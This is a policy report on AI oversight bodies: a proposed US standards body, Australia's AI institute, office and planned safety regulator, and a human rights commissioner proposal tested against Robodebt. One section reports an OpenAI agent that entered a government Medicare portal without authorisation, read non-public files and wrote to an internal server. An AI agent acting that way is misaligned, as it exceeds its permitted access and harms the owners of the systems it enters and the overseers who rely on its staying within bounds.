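In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written in July, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen and Elham Tabassi accepted that a body on the FINRA model could be a reasonable choice. They argued that whether it worked would depend on five unresolved problems. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser.

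Industry funding threatens the proposed standards body's independence. FINRA addresses this problem with a board on which public governors outnumber industry ones, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that this safeguard may not last, because public members can acquire conflicts of interest and the board then drifts from the public's priorities.

The body would face national security problems that FINRA never had. Testing a frontier model might reveal a new way to attack a power grid, which inspecting a stockbroker would not. With early access to every leading company's models, the body would also be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Working too closely with the intelligence agencies could effectively make it one of them, without their protections, but if it keeps too much distance, dangerous capabilities may go unexamined until an adversary finds them. Nguyen and colleagues would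 let a small group with security clearance advise on threats but not write the tests. They would also fix three levels of disclosure from the start: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details. Such a rule would be useful at CAISSI, which has stopped publishing.

Legitimacy is a problem abroad and at home. Allied governments may hesitate to accept standards from an American body funded by American companies, and the White House's brief block on British testing gives them another reason to hesitate. At home, people who worry about jobs, privacy or inequality may not trust a body that measures only the risks that concern companies and security agencies.

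An independent evaluator also needs access to models and skilled staff. Companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. Nguyen and colleagues want them to commit money and access together for several years, so that they can't quietly withdraw either. The access should include unreleased models that companies use internally. Most people who can run such tests work for the developers, so the plan also calls for scholarships, stable careers outside the companies and rules on conflicts of interest.

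The fifth problem is measurement. Models soon score so high on a benchmark that it no longer distinguishes between them, evaluators often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate goes out of date when the developer changes the system. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a company's safety processes and continuous monitoring instead of a model at one point in time. Such a certificate would stay valid longer, but a company can follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model, so the body would also need to keep testing the models.

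Their main remedy is to separate three functions and their funding. AI companies would not fund the standards, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Industry would pay for shared infrastructure, the testing tools that every evaluator uses, perhaps through MLCommons, an AI engineering organisation. Institutions with a record of public interest work would carry out the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing RAND, a research organisation with experience of classified work, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which defends civil rights.

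The division would stop a company from paying for the definition of "safe" that its own model has to meet. It is less clear who would pay the evaluators, since the companies' multi-year commitments could end up funding them. Nguyen and colleagues also don't name a source for the neutral money. The government is the obvious candidate, and it currently gives its own centre $10 million a year.

### The comparison with credit ratings

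A company that wants to sell bonds pays a credit-rating agency to judge how likely it is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that turned mortgages into securities could choose whichever agency offered the best rating, and agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Nguyen and colleagues call this the closest analogy to AI companies that fund their own evaluators.

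Safety claims about AI still rest on tests by the companies themselves or by evaluators they chose, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). An evaluator that reports bad results may lose its next contract, just as a strict credit rating agency could. The federation proposes an independent clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators, so that their income would no longer depend on pleasing a developer.

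A true copy of FINRA would avoid part of this problem. If the law made every frontier developer pay the same body, none could choose a more lenient assessor, and the fee would not depend on the result. But FINRA has thousands of members and can lose one without much harm. An AI body with three or six members would depend heavily on each of them, and any of them could threaten to leave as long as membership was voluntary. The companies' September plan has neither compulsory membership nor a public supervisor, so the comparison with credit-rating agencies is a stronger objection to it than to the version the White House considered in July.

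AI evaluators' mistakes are harder to detect than those of rating agencies. A bond is either repaid or not, so investors can eventually compare ratings with what happened. If a test misses a dangerous capability, people may not notice until someone uses that capability. Buyers might also take a pass as proof of safety, as many investors did with a top rating, especially if models had to pass before going on sale. Nguyen and colleagues want the body to say plainly that its early results are provisional.

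Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us...*, concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, worries more about White House control and prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator subject to it. The reports about CAISSI partly support this concern, because a body can lose its independence to the government that funds it as well as to an industry. An SEC-style supervisor with its own statute would have some protection against control by either.

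### Assessments of effects on rights

The tests that Hassabis proposed would not catch a hiring tool that rejects qualified women. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, companies left to themselves would probably measure whether AI can improve itself, how well it handles cyber, biological and chemical tasks, and whether people can control it. Nguyen, who wrote it, wants civil society groups to nominate an organisation that would tell companies which other harms, such as those to children, matter most. If the companies ignored its advice, the organisation could say so publicly or take the matter to a government overseer.

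Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy had already called for reserved seats for public interest organisations and protected funding for rights-based assessments, for example of privacy. Protecting the funding makes sense because the companies that fund the body have little reason to commission such assessments, which would be easy to cut. They also argue that American models compete abroad with cheaper ones, and that a certificate will help to sell them only if people there trust the body that issued it.

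An assessment can show that a model tends to favour men's job applications, but it can't make an employer reconsider the women it rejected. In the United States, that is the job of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against discrimination at work, including discrimination against disabled people. The commission could use the assessors' findings as evidence, but Nguyen and colleagues propose no duty to pass findings to existing regulators. The country also has no national human rights institution of the kind the Paris Principles describe, so no independent public body with a general rights mandate could take up the findings instead. Organisations of disabled people could fill some of the reserved seats, but the proposal does not mention them, so the body's founders would have to write them into its charter.

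## Australia in 2025 and 2026: an institute, a coordinating office and a planned safety regulator

In December 2025 the Australian government shelved a plan for mandatory AI rules and chose to rely on existing law. Eleven months later it promised a regulator that could penalise AI companies. In between, an OpenAI agent entered a government website without permission, and OpenAI took almost three months to tell the government. Australia now has a testing institute and an office that coordinates ministries. The government expects to put its new rules into law in early 2027.

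### From mandatory guardrails to an institute

The shelved plan covered everyday uses of AI as well as the models themselves. In September 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) gave the public four weeks to comment on ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. These would have imposed duties of fairness, accountability and transparency on companies that supply AI and on organisations that use it. Two months later a Senate committee backed the idea in its *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024), which recommended a single law for the whole economy. The law would define high-risk uses by general principles and list examples, including general-purpose models. Under such a law, an employer with a biased hiring tool and the developer of the model behind it could both have had duties.

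*Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities* (Fraser, 2026) traces the guardrails to two and a half years of consultation, which found that existing laws did not deal adequately with AI. Ed Husic, the minister behind the guardrails, lost the industry portfolio in May 2025. His successor, Tim Ayres, announced the AI Safety Institute on 25 November, and a week later the government published a National AI Plan without the guardrails.

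Ayres argued that Australia already had "strong, adaptive laws" on consumer rights, online safety and competition, but that the government lacked a body that could keep up with the technology and say when those laws needed updating. Under the plan, existing regulators stay responsible for AI harms in their own fields. The institute gives them independent advice so they can hold AI companies to Australian law, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*.

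Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, objects that ministers never acknowledged the contradiction with their own consultation. Ministers also scrapped a planned advisory body of AI experts after spending almost $200,000 searching for members, according to the Canberra news site Region (2026).

The institute is small. In April 2026 the Australian Government (2026) put its funding at A$29.8 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year. By comparison, the American testing centre gets US$10 million a year and the British institute roughly £60 million. The government also said that the institute "will not be a regulator".

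Australia's AI Safety Institute covers a wider subject than its British counterpart. It tests frontier models, but it also monitors how AI affects families, communities and businesses, and informs regulators about the harms it finds. It works with AI developers under memoranda of understanding and can't compel them to share a model. It has worked with partner countries to test how models perform in different languages and whether agents leak data or commit fraud. By July 2026 it had begun its own tests of frontier systems and finished a project on the risks of several agents interacting.

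### An office in the prime minister's department

On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that Australia would write AI standards into law after all, and he set up an Office of AI in his department to prepare them. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reports that he warned against leaving Australia's sovereignty and security to "foreign monopolies".

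The standards described in Anthony Albanese's *AI in Australia's interests* (2026) would require large data centres to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of their grid connection, cut consumption when the grid needs it and use water efficiently. Writers, artists and journalists would keep control over the use of their work in AI training. Little in the standards concerns dangerous models.

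These subjects fall under several ministers and partly under the states, which is a good reason to put the coordinator close to the prime minister. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) reports that the National Cabinet, where the prime minister meets the state and territory leaders, endorsed consistent rules for data centres on 26 August.

The office also has a promotional task. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* describes the office's job as designing and legislating the standards and helping to "unlock AI training in Australia". Officials who want developers to build data centres in the country have a reason to keep the rules light. Ministers see less of a conflict, because they expect strict rules to win the public consent that new data centres need.

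Within a week of Albanese's announcement, six ministers published a list of safety priorities for consumers. Rowland, Wells and colleagues, in *AI Consumer safety priorities*, divided the work by portfolio:

- The communications minister leads on a digital duty of care, which would oblige companies to design AI products safely and to deal with likely harms in advance.
- The attorney-general leads on privacy reform and on rules for automated decisions by federal agencies.
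- The employment minister takes up AI safety at work with employers and unions.
- An assistant minister in the Treasury portfolio examines whether consumer law can deal with surveillance pricing, in which a shop sets prices from what it knows about a customer, and with AI agents that buy things.

Another of the six, Andrew Charlton, had explained the thinking earlier that month. According to the law firm Maddocks, he distinguished everyday harms, such as those from automated decisions, from new kinds of risk at the frontier, such as systems that act with little human oversight. The ministers' priorities dealt with the everyday harms, while the frontier risks were still left to an institute without powers.

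### The agent in the Medicare portal

This changed because of an event that the government did not yet know about. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on Australia's health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which administers the scheme's payments, runs the site.

The agent's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. It read both public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). OpenAI described the agent as an experimental model used for internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of its public products. The company said it had not authorised these actions and had found no evidence that the agent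 reached medical records. Albanese said in November that officials did not believe the agent had reached any personal information, though they were still investigating.

The information took 84 days to reach the government. OpenAI sent it on 10 September by email to a public mailbox, and Services Australia passed the message to the national cyber security centre five days later. ABC News reported that Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay, and that the company apologised for both the breach and its response.

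Albanese later said the direct effects were minor, but that the incident was still serious and consequences in other areas might be graver. The government had depended on a foreign company to learn what had happened on its own server. Three months would have been long enough for the damage from a more harmful agent to spread.

### The committee's letter and the rapid review

Parliament had set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, three weeks before OpenAI's email, according to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) lists copyright, national security, control over data, consumer protection, deepfakes and cyber security among the committee's subjects.

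The committee took on a more urgent task because of the breach, and on 12 October it sent Albanese early advice. It wanted independent experts to work inside the leading AI companies and report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they gave security agencies early access to them. The committee called for the government to review the protection of its data immediately and for parliament to have a continuing inquiry into AI.

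Experts inside a company could have learned of the June breach without waiting for OpenAI to disclose it. But they would need a legal right to report what they saw, since companies usually require people on their premises to keep secrets. The condition on training is narrower, because it would have given Australia access to the model in the Medicare case only if OpenAI had trained it there.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. The letter also caused a dispute over the committee's independence. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported that the government had been accused of vetting the letter and that one senator was concerned about interference.

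Meanwhile, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* criticised both OpenAI and the government. It found that OpenAI had disclosed the breach too late and by an inadequate method. The government's well-tested procedures for malicious cyberattacks did not fit this new kind of incident. Officials were unsure whether it was new at all, so they did not consider early on what it meant for policy and regulation.

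The reviewers made 18 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them on 10 November. The main ones fall under five subjects:

- **Relations with developers.** The government should exchange information and staff with frontier AI companies and encourage them to do research, training and safety work in Australia, which would also give it more leverage over them.
- **Reporting.** It should consider making companies report AI safety incidents within a fixed time, including cases in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.
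- **Criminal law.** It should consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation. It should also consider an offence of "failure to prevent", for a developer that does not take reasonable steps to stop harmful conduct by its model.
- **Government systems.** Agencies should strengthen their basic defences, train staff in AI and make fewer systems reachable from the internet.
- **Preparedness.** Agencies in charge of national crisis plans should report by the end of 2026 on how AI changes the hazards they plan for, and the AI Safety Institute should consider what capacity it needs.

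Under several of these, the government need only "consider" or "explore" a measure, so accepting them committed it to little. The proposed offence would still fill a gap in the law. It is unclear whether the June breach broke any Australian law, and Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges for that reason. Many crimes require a person to have intended or known about the act, which is hard to prove when an AI agent chose it. An offence of failing to prevent harm would depend instead on the precautions the company took.

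The government released the recommendations at once but withheld the full review for a time, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, told reporters that the review showed Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections". The published text is less positive about the procedures for incidents like this one.

### The planned safety regulator

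On the day it accepted the recommendations, the government announced that its AI standards would also cover safety and security, and that a new regulator would enforce those parts. They would apply to all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists six duties for the companies:

1. Maintain security controls at every stage of developing and deploying a model.
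2. Identify and reduce the major risks of their models.
3. Notify the government of cybersecurity incidents.
4. Allow independent assessments of their models.
5. Publish and maintain safety and security frameworks that cover governance, risk management and transparency.
6. Respond to changes in the standards as the technology develops.

The first duty would cover models like the one that entered the Medicare portal. That model was for internal use, so a law that applied only to released products would not have covered it.

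The third duty also covers misaligned behaviour, according to ABC News, and the government wants rapid notification. If the deadline is counted from when a company discovers an incident, a company that monitors its agents poorly will get more time than one that monitors them well. The act could prevent this by requiring companies to monitor their agents and keep records of what the agents do.

Under the fourth duty, the AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). This would give it a legal basis for access to a model even if the developer objected, which the British institute lacks. But its findings could then lead to a penalty, so the Tony Blair Institute's concern that companies would become guarded with testers applies here too. The duty also would not resolve a conflict with a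 request like the one the White House made in September.

Staffing is a more immediate problem. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wanted clear skill requirements for the people who test models and investigate serious incidents. Its chief executive asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" With about A$7.5 million a year, the institute could hardly assess every frontier model closely and also advise every regulator.

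### What the government has not decided

The announcement left open most of the choices that would determine how strong the regulator is.

The government has promised "significant" penalties but has not set amounts. A fine that would ruin an Australian company might barely affect OpenAI or Google, which is why some laws set fines as a share of worldwide revenue.

The plan also lacks thresholds. The government defines frontier AI companies as the developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). A company that only might fit this definition can't tell from it whether the duties apply. A threshold based on computing power or test results would be clearer, though it would go out of date faster.

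The government has not said where the regulator will sit. The industry department has the technical staff, but it promotes the industry. The prime minister's department has the authority to settle disputes between ministries, but its Office of AI is trying to attract developers. The home affairs department leads on the national security side of AI and might give less weight to other harms. A separate agency would avoid these conflicts but take longer to build.

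The regulator's independence depends on details the government has not yet published, such as who appoints and can dismiss its head, whether a minister can direct it in a particular case, and who pays for it. Ministers expect to legislate in early 2027 but have set no date for introducing the bill.

### The eSafety Commissioner as a model

Australia already has a technology regulator of this kind, the eSafety Commissioner, first appointed in 2015. The commissioner's office describes itself as the first government agency in the world dedicated to keeping people safer online. It enforces the Online Safety Act 2021 and, since December 2025, a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. This record shows that Australia is willing to impose rules on large foreign companies without waiting for other countries.

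An AI regulator would be able to see less from outside than the commissioner can. Anyone can report an abusive post, and the commissioner's staff can look at it themselves, but nobody in Australia can observe an experimental model inside an American company until it does something on an Australian server. The AI regulator would therefore rely much more on incident reports and independent assessments, and would need strong penalties for companies that concealed information.

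The regulator's leverage also depends on where companies put their data centres. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, told the Australian Financial Review that the regulator would be effective only if Australia became part of the frontier AI supply chain. She wants the country to attract data centres for training models, and named the current copyright arrangements as the first obstacle. Companies with data centres in Australia would have more to lose from breaking its rules, but the government might hesitate to penalise them because it would have more to lose if they left. Arabia's condition is too strong, since the eSafety Commissioner's authority comes from the companies' Australian users.

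### How the work is divided

For now, Australia keeps safety, promotion and enforcement in different bodies, although the Office of AI combines safety and promotion. The table includes the planned regulator as the government has described it.

| Body | Main work on AI | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | Tests models, monitors harms, advises regulators | None |
| Office of AI | Coordinates ministries and prepares the standards law | None |
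| National AI Centre | Helps businesses and other organisations adopt AI | None |
| eSafety Commissioner | Deals with harm online, whether or not AI causes it | Enforces online safety law |
| Privacy regulator | Oversees the use of personal data, including in automated decisions | Enforces the Privacy Act |
| Consumer regulators | Deal with misleading conduct and unsafe products | Enforce consumer law |
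| Planned safety regulator | Would supervise frontier AI companies | Would impose penalties |

The National AI Centre works closely with the institute, turning the institute's findings into practical guidance for businesses and the public so that the testers don't have to run an advice service. However, both belong to the industry department, so the same minister is responsible for AI safety and for the spread of AI through the economy.

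Other regulators still oversee AI in their own fields. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, for example, regulates AI in medical software. The institute advises these regulators but can't give them orders.

Skills and education are spread more widely still, and none of the safety bodies has charge of them. The Australian Government lists these arrangements:

- The employment department discusses training and the effects of AI on jobs with employers and unions, and a public agency, Jobs and Skills Australia, studies which occupations AI is changing.
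- Ten Jobs and Skills Councils, which industry leads together with unions and governments, deal with AI training in their own industries.
- The National AI Centre and a public college in New South Wales offer a million free places on a short online course in using AI responsibly. A separate A$47 million programme pays for graduate training in AI and other new technologies.
- The states and territories developed a framework for generative AI in schools together with non-government school bodies, and the federal government has put A$5 million into pilots.
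- For the wider public, the government has promised a national strategy on media literacy.

This division of work uses colleges and schools that already reach millions of people, far more than a small safety body could. It also lets the institute concentrate on testing. However, most of these programmes teach people to use AI at work or to recognise false material. People whom an AI system has treated unfairly also need to know which regulator to approach, and the public has no single office to ask.

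Practical trials are also spread across different programs. Federal agencies can develop AI tools on GovAI, a secure government platform, and a fund supports new products through joint projects between businesses and researchers. The tasks announced for the safety regulator do not include running a sandbox or test bed.

### The committee's final report

The Joint Select Committee published its final report in November, with more than 40 recommendations. The committee supported an AI safety regulator and called for a permanent parliamentary committee to oversee AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. A permanent committee could question the regulator, the Office of AI and the institute together, which no minister outside the prime minister's office is well placed to do.

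Much of the report concerned the economy. The committee wanted developers to pay Australian creators whose work they use for training, with penalties for those that don't. It had heard that workers often feel management imposes AI on them, and recommended that employers consult staff before introducing it. It also proposed support programmes and awareness campaigns for small firms, which want to use AI but lack money and time. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* adds that the committee favoured more data centres, computing capacity reserved for domestic use, and conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia.

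The committee looked at promotion and safety together but did not propose putting them in one body. None of its recommendations is law, and the government has not yet responded to them.

### Everyday uses and existing law

Fraser's main complaint in July was that nobody had coordinated the different parts of Australian policy. Most of the consumer safety priorities had already been promised or recommended. The government had committed to a digital duty of care in 2024, and a royal commission had recommended better rules for automated government decisions in 2023. The role and powers of the Office of AI were unclear. Fraser wanted a better-funded and more independent institute, with a clearer remit and stronger powers over both the companies that provide AI and the organisations that use it.

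The November announcement would partly address this by giving frontier developers legal duties and a regulator to enforce them, although the powers would go to a new body instead of the institute. Organisations that use AI are not its main target. The six standards would place no new duty on a bank that uses a biased system to turn down loans, or an employer that uses one to reject applicants. The shelved guardrails would have covered many such cases.

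The government says existing law already covers them. In its April response to the Senate committee, it listed laws on privacy, consumer protection, discrimination, online safety, and workplace health and safety, among others. For example, an employer who unlawfully rejects women is responsible whether a manager or a program made the choice. In October 2025, Treasury similarly found consumer law broadly fit to deal with AI. Relying on existing laws also spares businesses a second set of rules for the same conduct and leaves cases with regulators who know the field.

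The weakness is that people may not find out when something has gone wrong. A job applicant who receives a standard rejection may not know that a program sorted the applications or that it marked her down. From 10 December 2026 the Privacy Act will require the organisations it regulates to say in their privacy policies how they use personal information in substantially automated decisions that significantly affect people. She could then learn that an employer covered by the act uses such a system, but not why the system rejected her. A 2022 review of the act proposed a right to ask for meaningful information about how such decisions are made. The government is considering this proposal as part of its work on automated decisions in public services, which would not obviously help someone applying to a private company.

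A regulator with technical staff could test the hiring tool for bias, with expert help from the institute. Existing law could therefore protect people much better than it does now, if regulators had the money to investigate without waiting for complaints. The government has not shown that they do. In arguing for reliance on existing law, it has therefore made a stronger case about who is legally responsible than about who would detect the harm.

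The industry department consulted 21 other agencies on the April response. They included the eSafety Commissioner and the department responsible for disability policy, but not the Australian Human Rights Commission. The commission handles discrimination complaints, has a disability discrimination commissioner and proposed an AI Safety Commissioner in 2021. Unless the 2027 bill requires the regulator and the institute to share relevant findings with the commission, it may never receive evidence that a model puts disabled applicants at a disadvantage.

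## The Australian Human Rights Commission's proposed AI Safety Commissioner

The Australian Human Rights Commission proposed a national AI Safety Commissioner in March 2021, more than two years before Britain set up its AI safety institute. The commissioner would have advised regulators, government and business, and could have investigated AI systems that threatened people's rights, but could not have fined anyone or shut a system down. Cosmos, a science magazine, put the proposal first among the 38 recommendations of the commission's three-year study. According to Brookes in *AI Act needed to protect human rights*, the government of the day ignored the study. The present government has not created the office either.

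### An expert for other regulators

Farthing, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights and Technology Final Report*, concentrated on decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people, such as whether to approve a loan or pay a benefit. They gave the commissioner four tasks:

- train existing regulators in how companies and agencies in their field use AI;
- monitor and investigate trends in AI, especially where people's rights are at risk;
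- give policy makers independent advice;
- issue guidance to government and business on complying with the law and with ethical requirements.

The commissioner's main job would be training regulators. Lending rules, for example, still apply when a bank uses software to judge whether a borrower is likely to repay, but the financial supervisor needs to know where such software tends to go wrong. The commissioner's staff would teach the supervisor this, and the supervisor would keep its powers over the bank.

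Australia's privacy regulator supported a central source of technical expertise and saw merit in Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a model. That centre never gained its planned independence. The Australian proposal would have avoided this by making the commissioner an independent statutory office from the start, funded entirely or mostly by the government.

The commission had no preference between a standalone office and one within an existing body. The eSafety Commissioner is a separate office, but the communications regulator employs its staff. The National Children's Commissioner works inside the Human Rights Commission and can draw on that commission's other experts. Either arrangement would have spared a small office the cost of building its own administration.

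### Why the commission did not want another enforcer

The commissioner's one strong power would have been to investigate or audit the development and use of AI in some circumstances. Farthing and colleagues expected the office to use it sparingly and to get most of its information from public sources or cooperating companies. The Digital Industry Group, which represents companies including Google and Facebook, opposed close scrutiny of algorithms because it might expose commercial secrets and deter investment. The New South Wales Council for Civil Liberties wanted audits for bias, backed by fines and bans. The commission accepted the proposal for audits but left penalties to existing regulators.

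Farthing and colleagues thought that regulating particular uses of AI would work better than regulating the technology, because AI is a group of technologies with almost unlimited uses, many of which have nothing to do with human rights. Most people who commented agreed that no single body should regulate every use of AI.

The argument is convincing for lending or hiring, where regulators already have relevant laws. It is weaker for today's general-purpose models, which appeared some years after the report. The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare website in 2026 would have fallen outside the report's main concern because it was not deciding anyone's loan or benefit. The safety regulator that the government planned in November 2026 is meant for such cases.

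The commission also considered whether the office should promote innovation. Some government and business organisations saw nothing unusual in one body promoting both innovation and human rights, but others expected the two aims to conflict. The commission decided against giving the office this role, arguing that many companies already have a commercial reason to promote AI, while far fewer bodies work to protect people's rights when others use it.

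The proposal allowed the commissioner some tasks beyond safety. The commissioner could lead a taskforce advising on regulatory sandboxes, as long as these tested how to uphold human rights. The commissioner could also write a tool to help companies assess their systems' effects on rights and, in time, take on public education. Universities and professional bodies, rather than the commissioner's small expert office, would teach engineers to consider human rights when they design a product. The commissioner would therefore have a wide remit over harms, with only a narrow role in promotion.

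### Technology that disabled people cannot use

Fifteen of the 38 recommendations concern disability, and most deal with ordinary digital technology rather than AI. The commission distinguished being able to obtain a product from being able to use it, which it called functional access. For example, a blind customer can own a bank card but be unable to enter a PIN on a flat touchscreen. A voice-controlled assistant is useless to someone who cannot speak, and facial recognition at an airport can fail for people with facial differences.

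Some of these barriers appeared when an organisation replaced a service that had worked. Transport operators, for example, put information into phone apps and removed Braille or spoken announcements. The government's contact-tracing app, COVIDSafe, at first had features that blind people could not use. Employers advertised jobs only online and ran their internal systems on inaccessible software. The commission found no comprehensive national data on the problem, but called it pervasive. About 4.4 million Australians, roughly one in five, had a disability at the time.

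The Disability Discrimination Act already prohibits discrimination in employment, education and the supply of goods and services, but only a person affected by a breach can seek a remedy. That person complains to the Human Rights Commission, which can investigate and broker a settlement but can't make a binding decision. If the talks fail, the complainant has to go to a federal court and risk heavy legal costs. Settlements are usually confidential and apply only to the two parties, so one bank may replace its inaccessible payment terminals while its competitors keep using the same model.

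The commission asked the attorney-general to write a binding standard under section 31 of the act, as earlier governments had done for education, buildings and public transport. The standard would cover computers, phones, websites, cash and ticket machines, the controls of connected household appliances, and instruction manuals. It could set staged deadlines to give manufacturers time to redesign their products. Farthing and colleagues conceded that this would not solve the enforcement problem, since disabled people would still have to complain and prove their case. Existing standards had clarified the law but had not always led to sanctions against those who broke it.

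Several existing bodies would share the work:

- The Disability Discrimination Commissioner, a member of the Human Rights Commission, was already due to review the existing standards in 2021. The review would consider how to monitor compliance and make complaints easier, and would inform the new standard.
- The National Disability Insurance Agency, which funds support for disabled people, would review its rules with a view to paying for more internet plans, computers and phones.
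- Ministers responsible for disability would include accessible technology in the next national disability strategy.
- Governments would favour suppliers that follow accessibility standards in their own operations.

None of the fifteen recommendations gives the AI Safety Commissioner a task. The office would have a general duty to consider AI's effects on vulnerable and marginalised people, but no formal link to the bodies above. This leaves a gap between the two halves of the report. A blind applicant might apply for a job through a fully accessible website and still be rejected because a biased model ranked her low. The new standard would cover the website and the AI Safety Commissioner could study the model, but she would still have to make a complaint herself to pursue a discrimination claim.

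### Robodebt

Robodebt is a good test of the proposal because the government itself caused the harm. The scheme, which began in 2015, sent debt notices to people whose reported income did not match tax office data. It spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, a method called income averaging. A student who earned A$26,000 in six months, then claimed benefits while out of work for the other six, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The scheme could then treat her accurate reports as false and demand the benefits back.

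The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reported that it collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. The minister Bill Shorten put the number of victims at 433,000, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* put it at more than 500,000.

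The royal commission, a public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its final report, published in July 2023. According to an overview of the findings by APRA (2024), the Australian financial supervisor, the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income.

An AI Safety Commissioner would have had the best chance to help before Robodebt began. *Human Rights and Technology Final Report • Summary* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021) recommends that federal agencies be required to complete a human rights impact assessment before using AI to make administrative decisions. They would have to consult the people most likely to be affected and check whether legislation authorised the system, whether it automated a decision that needed an official's judgment, and whether a person could review the result. An honest assessment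 of Robodebt's legal basis should have stopped it. But the commissioner could not have rejected a dishonest or careless assessment, and the department wanted the scheme to save billions of dollars.

Income averaging is simple arithmetic, so officials could have argued that it was not AI. The Human Rights Commission treated automation as a form of AI in its recommendation on giving people reasons for decisions, and Parliament would also have needed to define the commissioner's remit that broadly.

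The next opportunity came at the end of 2016, when the scheme was already under heavy public criticism, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The commissioner could have audited the method, compared a sample of debts with payslips and reported the errors to parliament. Ministers would have found that report harder to dismiss than complaints from people who could see only their own debt notice.

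They might still have dismissed it. The government continued to base debts solely on averaging until November 2019. The prime minister's statement says that ministers ignored repeated warnings from victims, public servants, community organisations and legal experts. Their political opponents wrote that statement, but it is supported by the fact that the practice continued for three years after the public criticism.

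Robodebt ended after the Federal Court found it unlawful. The government then settled a class action in 2020 and cancelled all debts that relied on averaging. The proposed commissioner had no stated power to bring such a case or to suspend the scheme while a court considered it. With either power, the office might have ended Robodebt up to three years earlier.

The commission wanted anyone affected by an AI-informed government decision to have the right to a full review, generally by an independent tribunal. A review could correct one person's debt, but a department could cancel that debt and keep sending notices to everyone else. An adviser to regulators is therefore a weak check on a government determined to continue. The office would have needed at least the right to go to court over the government's own systems.

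The proposed audit of all government uses of AI would still be useful, because without a complete list of these systems, nobody outside government can tell where another Robodebt might begin. MLex's *Australian watchdog urges greater transparency in government AI use* (2026) reports that only four of 23 agencies with authority to make automated decisions had disclosed that they did so, as freedom of information law requires. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported in July 2026 that new rules were still being prepared under the attorney-general.

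### Requests in 2025 and 2026

The commission has continued to call for the office, now often under the shorter title "AI Commissioner". It included the proposal in its submission on the mandatory guardrails that ministers later dropped (Australian Human Rights Commission, 2024). Because creating the office would take time, it also wanted the government to strengthen existing regulators in the meantime.

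In August 2025, Human Rights Commissioner Finlay argued in *Embedding human rights into AI laws is good for business* (2025) that rights should be written into AI law. The Australian Human Rights Commission's April 2026 fact sheet, *Technology*, accepted that the government's AI Safety Institute might meet the 2021 recommendation "to some extent" but still called for an AI Commissioner. The institute advises regulators but lacks statutory independence and the power to conduct compulsory audits.

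When the prime minister announced the Office of AI in July, Finlay (2026), in *Human Rights Belong at the Centre of Australia's AI Future*, welcomed it but said human rights were missing and should be a "central and express part" of Australia's AI agenda. In the article, she does not ask for a seat on the office, a duty to consult the commission, shared staff or separate funding. Ministers could therefore accept her argument and mention human rights in a policy document without changing how the office works.

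The 2021 report was more specific on two of these points. It suggested a place for the Human Rights Commission on the new office's advisory council, and it asked the government to fund the commission to write guidelines on discrimination by AI. Electronic Frontiers Australia (2026), a digital rights organisation, has since gone further and asked for an independent AI regulator and an enforceable federal human rights act.

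Disability organisations that contributed to the 2021 report emphasised enforcement. Blind Citizens Australia wanted mandatory standards, and the Digital Gap Initiative said that voluntary ones would achieve little without a formal mandate. Several organisations also wanted a strong, independent regulator to oversee the new standard. A seat on an AI body would give these organisations influence over its plans, but disabled people would still have to bring their own cases.

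### Whether rights belong in a safety remit

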